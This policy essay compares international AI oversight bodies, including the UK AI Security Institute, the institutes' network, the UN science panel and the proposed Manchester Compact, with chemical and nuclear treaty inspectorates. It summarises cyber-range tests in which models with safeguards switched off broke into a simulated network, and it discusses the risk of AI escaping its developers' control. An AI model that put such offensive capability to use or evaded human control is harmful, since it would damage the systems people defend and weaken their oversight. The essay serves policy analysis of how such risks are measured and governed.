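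The institute has no legal power to demand a model. In the Prime Minister's Office's November announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. Companies have reasons to accept, since the institute works with government security specialists and a refusal would look bad. But a company that volunteers a model can also choose which version to hand over and when.

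### Testing GPT-6.2 Astra

The institute tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The builders of earlier ranges had left a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had none, so a model had to discover its own way in.

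| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The newer Astra model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do on its ranges before. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a much easier range, a small and weakly defended network, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

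The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. Public users of GPT-6.2 Astra get the version with safeguards. Twelve successes in twelve runs also leave the exact success rate uncertain, because a model that succeeded 78% of the time would succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is still striking, since that model never got through.

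The test was too easy for the models it was built to measure. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Now that two models succeed every time, the institute can use Zero Energy to compare future models only by speed and cost. The four days of testing took five months to prepare, and the institute will have to repeat that work for a harder range. It has so far reported results only for OpenAI's models, but expects to test other companies' models.

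The tests ended four days before OpenAI released the model, and the report came out two weeks after. OpenAI may have seen the results privately, but outsiders could not use them to question the release. The company had already rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework, and the institute said its results supported this rating.

This speed will be harder to match for chemical and biological weapons. Researchers can run a complete simulated hacking attack on a computer, but fully testing whether AI can help make a nerve agent would mean making one. They have to limit their tests to written answers or use harmless substitutes, as Active Site did in its laboratory trial.

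### Advice to a prime minister

On 29 November, two days before the Zero Energy report, the institute wrote a four-page letter to Burnham about the risks of advanced AI. The government published it the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

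The same day, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The OPCW's Director-General can take nearly three months to reply in writing to the Scientific Advisory Board.

The letter did not create the policy, though. Two months earlier, Burnham had proposed using Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to broker a global AI agreement, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. He also asked for the letter to be published, and it supported his case. The OPCW, by contrast, publishes its board's reports whether or not they suit the Director-General. The British arrangement will be easier to judge when the institute has advice that the Prime Minister does not want to hear.

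The government has money to act on the advice. Its latest Budget added £500 million, several times the OPCW's yearly budget, for testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Budget did not specify how much of this would go to the institute.

### Institutes in other countries

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025 and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That September it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. It didn't need permission because DeepSeek lets anyone download the weights, the numbers a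 model learns in training. A foreign inspector could not examine a closed Chinese or American model this way.

The European Union has gone furthest in law. Its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, demand access to them, including their source code, and fine companies that refuse. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began in August 2026. The Commission also selects a panel of independent scientists who can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model, which may lead the Commission to investigate. No adviser to the OPCW or the BWC can start an investigation by a regulator. The Commission's powers apply to models that companies offer in Europe, so a model used only inside a company's American laboratory would largely fall outside them.

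#### The network

The institutes set up an international network in 2024. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (AI Security Institute, 2026). China, India and Russia are not members. In 2026 the members met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference, and AI companies and civil society groups also attended the meeting.

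The *Mission Statement* of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes commits members to little. They "plan" to advance research on the risks of advanced AI and to share the most relevant results "as appropriate", so a member that finds something alarming in a company's model doesn't have to tell the others. Countries whose companies compete with each other would probably not have accepted a stronger commitment.

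The network's joint tests are a more practical achievement. In the first round, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on its general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. Llama's weights were public, so nobody had to share a company's secrets. Later rounds covered more languages and AI agents. Like the OPCW's proficiency tests for laboratories, the exercises show whether two institutes measure alike, but not whether they would share a worrying result about a closed model.

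### The International AI Safety Report

Participants at the British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 agreed to convene a global panel of AI experts inspired by the UN's climate panel, according to Quartz. The panel produced the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

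Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominated people to an advisory panel for the 2025 report, and 96 experts contributed in all. The nominees comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what the report says, so governments cannot block a sentence, unlike in a BWC meeting. But no government has to accept the findings, and the report makes no policy recommendations.

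The International AI Safety Report mainly assesses published research and does no model testing of its own. This makes it broad, but new developments can quickly date it. Writing for the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. About two weeks later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done far better than its predecessors on several hard benchmarks, and Bengio had to add a note before publication. In late 2025 the team began issuing shorter updates between the yearly reports. Even that schedule could not keep pace with a jump like the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but the report does put test results beside other evidence and explain where experts disagree.

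### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, after governments committed to it at a summit in 2024. The Secretary-General proposed 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against. They serve three-year terms as individuals.

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and gathered in person in Madrid in April. According to the United Nations, it was due to launch a preliminary report on 1 July, 120 days after its first meeting. The OPCW's AI group took 14 months to publish its report, but that report addressed narrower questions in more technical detail.

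Governments have less control over this panel than over the UN's panels on climate and biodiversity, where they help choose the questions, review drafts and approve summaries for policymakers. A climate assessment takes six or seven years and a biodiversity assessment about three, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The AI panel must report every year and can issue shorter briefs in between, with lighter scientific checks.

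The panel's independence was a compromise. A bloc of 134 developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council's analysis, had negotiated for the bloc. There was wide agreement on keeping technology companies at a distance, yet four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Banning company staff would deprive the panel of expertise.

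The founding resolution did not specify how the panel should set its rules, whereas the OPCW's board works under written terms. Oweke reports that governments could not agree on detailed principles and passed a vague text instead. They also gave the administrative work to a group drawn from many UN agencies because they did not want one UN office to run it. The panel can therefore decide much for itself, but it will have no procedure to point to when a government first objects to a finding.

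The resolution also restricts the panel to the non-military domain. AI in a state's weapons programme is outside its remit, although a civilian's misuse of chemistry software might fall within it.

| | UK AI Security Institute | Institutes' network | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The government hires staff | Each member sends its own | The chair picks writers; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
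| Who sets the questions | The institute and ministers | Members together | The chair and writers, within an agreed scope | The panel, within its UN mandate |
| How often it reports | When tests finish | After joint exercises | Yearly, with updates | Yearly, with optional briefs |
| Access to models | Some before release, by agreement | Whatever members arrange | None of its own | None of its own |
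| Power over companies | None | None | None | None |

### Treaty bodies as models for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI argued in *Governance of Superintelligence* that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for the most powerful AI projects. An international authority would inspect systems above some threshold of ability or computing power, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they deployed their models. These powers would go far beyond what the UK institute can do now.

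In *We Need an AI Equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), the technology executives Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt called for a panel modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They argued that governments first needed an independent account of what AI can do and where it is heading. Such a panel is much easier to create than an inspectorate, and the UN now has one. Climate scientists publish their measurements, but much of the best evidence about new AI models stays inside the companies that build them, so a panel that reads only published work will miss it.

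*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) separates four jobs that proposals for international AI bodies tend to combine. It describes a commission to build scientific consensus, an organisation to set standards and monitor compliance, a partnership to widen access to AI, and a joint project on safety research. States at the BWC have tied two such jobs together, which has slowed both. Separate bodies could proceed at different speeds, but developing countries might then have less reason to accept the monitoring.

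The OPCW gets less attention than the IAEA in this debate. *Governing Dual-Use Technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) includes it in a study of five sets of security agreements that looks for lessons for AI. The OPCW is the better match in two respects. The CWC's rules are the same for everyone, and the United States and Russia both admitted inspectors to watch them destroy their stockpiles. The five recognised nuclear powers, by contrast, accept IAEA inspection only at facilities they choose to offer, and full safeguards fall on states that renounced nuclear weapons. The United States and China lead in AI, so a close copy of the IAEA could exempt the countries that matter most.

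#### Private developers and the duty to admit inspectors

Private companies build the leading AI models, and no treaty obliges a government to let foreign inspectors into their laboratories. Private ownership makes an inspectorate harder to run but does not rule one out. Chemical companies were also private when states wrote the CWC, but states agreed to inspections, and the OPCW now visits chemical plants every year.

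The lack of an AI treaty is the bigger problem. Governments negotiated the CWC for more than a decade, and it took four more years to enter into force. OpenAI's models, by contrast, went from never solving Zero Energy to solving it every time within one generation. An AI treaty could set broad duties and leave the technical thresholds to an annex with a faster amendment rule, as the CWC does, but even with that rule, adding the Novichoks took about 20 months.

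#### Software that copies

In *The Nuclear Governance Model Won't Work for AI* (2023), Afina and Lewis of Chatham House, a British policy institute, objected to the nuclear comparison. Inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium, but AI has no equivalent unit to count. As with microbes, someone can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing.

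Computer chips are easier to count. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed checking large training runs by checking the chips that perform them:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a record of part of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps a full account of the training run.
3. Inspectors take a sample of the chips and repeat parts of the calculation to see whether the records match the developer's account.
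4. Authorities track chip sales, so that nobody can build up a large stock in secret.

This resembles the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material. It might work for rules about training if inspectors can trust the chips' records. It would do much less to control a finished model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. If a thief or the developer had already spread the weights, an inspector could not find every copy or take the copies back.

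#### No agreed banned object

The CWC bans chemical weapons, and states agree on what those are, but they have no comparable agreement on what counts as dangerous AI. One option is to copy the CWC's general purpose criterion and ban AI intended for prohibited purposes. Existing treaties already cover much of what such a ban would prohibit.

A rule based on intent would also miss the danger that worries Burnham most, a system that escapes its developers' control without anyone intending it. Rules for that danger would have to cover a model's abilities or the safeguards around it. OpenAI's "Critical" rating is a threshold of this kind, but the company set it and can change it. Institutes in several countries could turn such a threshold into a shared test, though they would have to replace it as often as the UK institute has had to replace its cyber ranges.

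#### The United States and China

Each country fears that inspectors would learn its methods or that a limit would make it lose a lead. The United States has also rejected global governance of AI at the UN. But both countries have supported narrower work, such as the OPCW's study of AI. Supporting that study required neither country to give anything up, so it was a much smaller test than admitting inspectors to a leading AI laboratory would be.

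The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to arms control during the Cold War despite their rivalry, but both had arsenals to bargain over and a shared interest in keeping other countries from acquiring their own. Washington and Beijing would have a comparable interest in stopping terrorists from using AI to make a weapon, but they have much less reason to slow their own companies. An agreement on misuse therefore looks more achievable than one that limits the development of the strongest models.

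### Links with the weapons treaties

The clearest written link between the institutes and a weapons treaty is still a suggestion by a subgroup of the OPCW's AI working group that its long-term work should align with theirs (OPCW, 2025). The working group's final report listed AI safety frameworks, UN bodies and non-governmental organisations among the outside ties to strengthen, but not the institutes.

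There appears to be no public agreement between any AI institute and the OPCW, the IAEA or the BWC's support unit. This is odd, because their knowledge is complementary. The institutes have early access to models and staff who know how to test them. The OPCW and its laboratories know which steps in making a chemical weapon are difficult, and therefore which answers from a model would matter. Without that knowledge, a test designer might rate a model as dangerous for repeating what is already in textbooks.

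Secrecy is one likely reason. An institute that tests an unreleased model has duties to the company that provided it, and detailed results on nerve agents could help an attacker. Such results would be hard to keep secret in an international body with 193 members. But the institutes could share their test methods without the results, and the OPCW could review the questions without seeing a model's answers.

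The AI safety institutes could contribute to this scientific advice without a new treaty. All nine countries in their network belong to both the CWC and the BWC, so any of them could nominate an institute scientist for the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, or send one to the BWC's proposed Review Group if states create it. The institutes could also help design the exercises with automated laboratories that the OPCW's group recommended. The network could set up a joint exercise on a harmless chemical and invite OPCW staff to help write it.

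### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Its central principle is that humans must always keep control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office set out four guardrails, each of which resembles something in a weapons treaty.

| Proposed guardrail | Closest counterpart in a weapons treaty | What Britain has not yet specified |
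|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can see when it goes wrong and step in | The basic ban or obligation | How anyone would show that a system meets this |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Declarations | What they must report, how soon and to whom |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Inspections | Who appoints the experts and what they may see |
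| AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Peaceful cooperation and export controls | Who decides which users to exclude |

The announcement offers other countries the expertise of the UK institute, which will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. It doesn't mention a treaty, an inspectorate or a permanent staff. The arrangement would give one country's institute a large part in writing the standards. Many G20 governments have no comparable body and may welcome the help, but others may ask why Britain should set the tests.

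The G20's one advantage over the institutes' network is that China, India and Russia are members. But it works by consensus, it has no secretariat of its own, and its agreements are not legally binding. A G20 compact could quickly produce a common statement, but governments would still have to pass laws before companies had to report incidents or admit outside experts. If it only asked companies to cooperate, it would add little to what the UK institute already has.

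Britain will also have to win over governments that see AI mainly as a source of growth. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), dated 2 September and produced under the American presidency of the G20, opens with AI's promise for productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress. Burnham made the same argument when he spoke of health care and new jobs. Like Article X of the BWC, his fourth guardrail, which promises AI for science and medicine, offers something to countries that care more about access than control.
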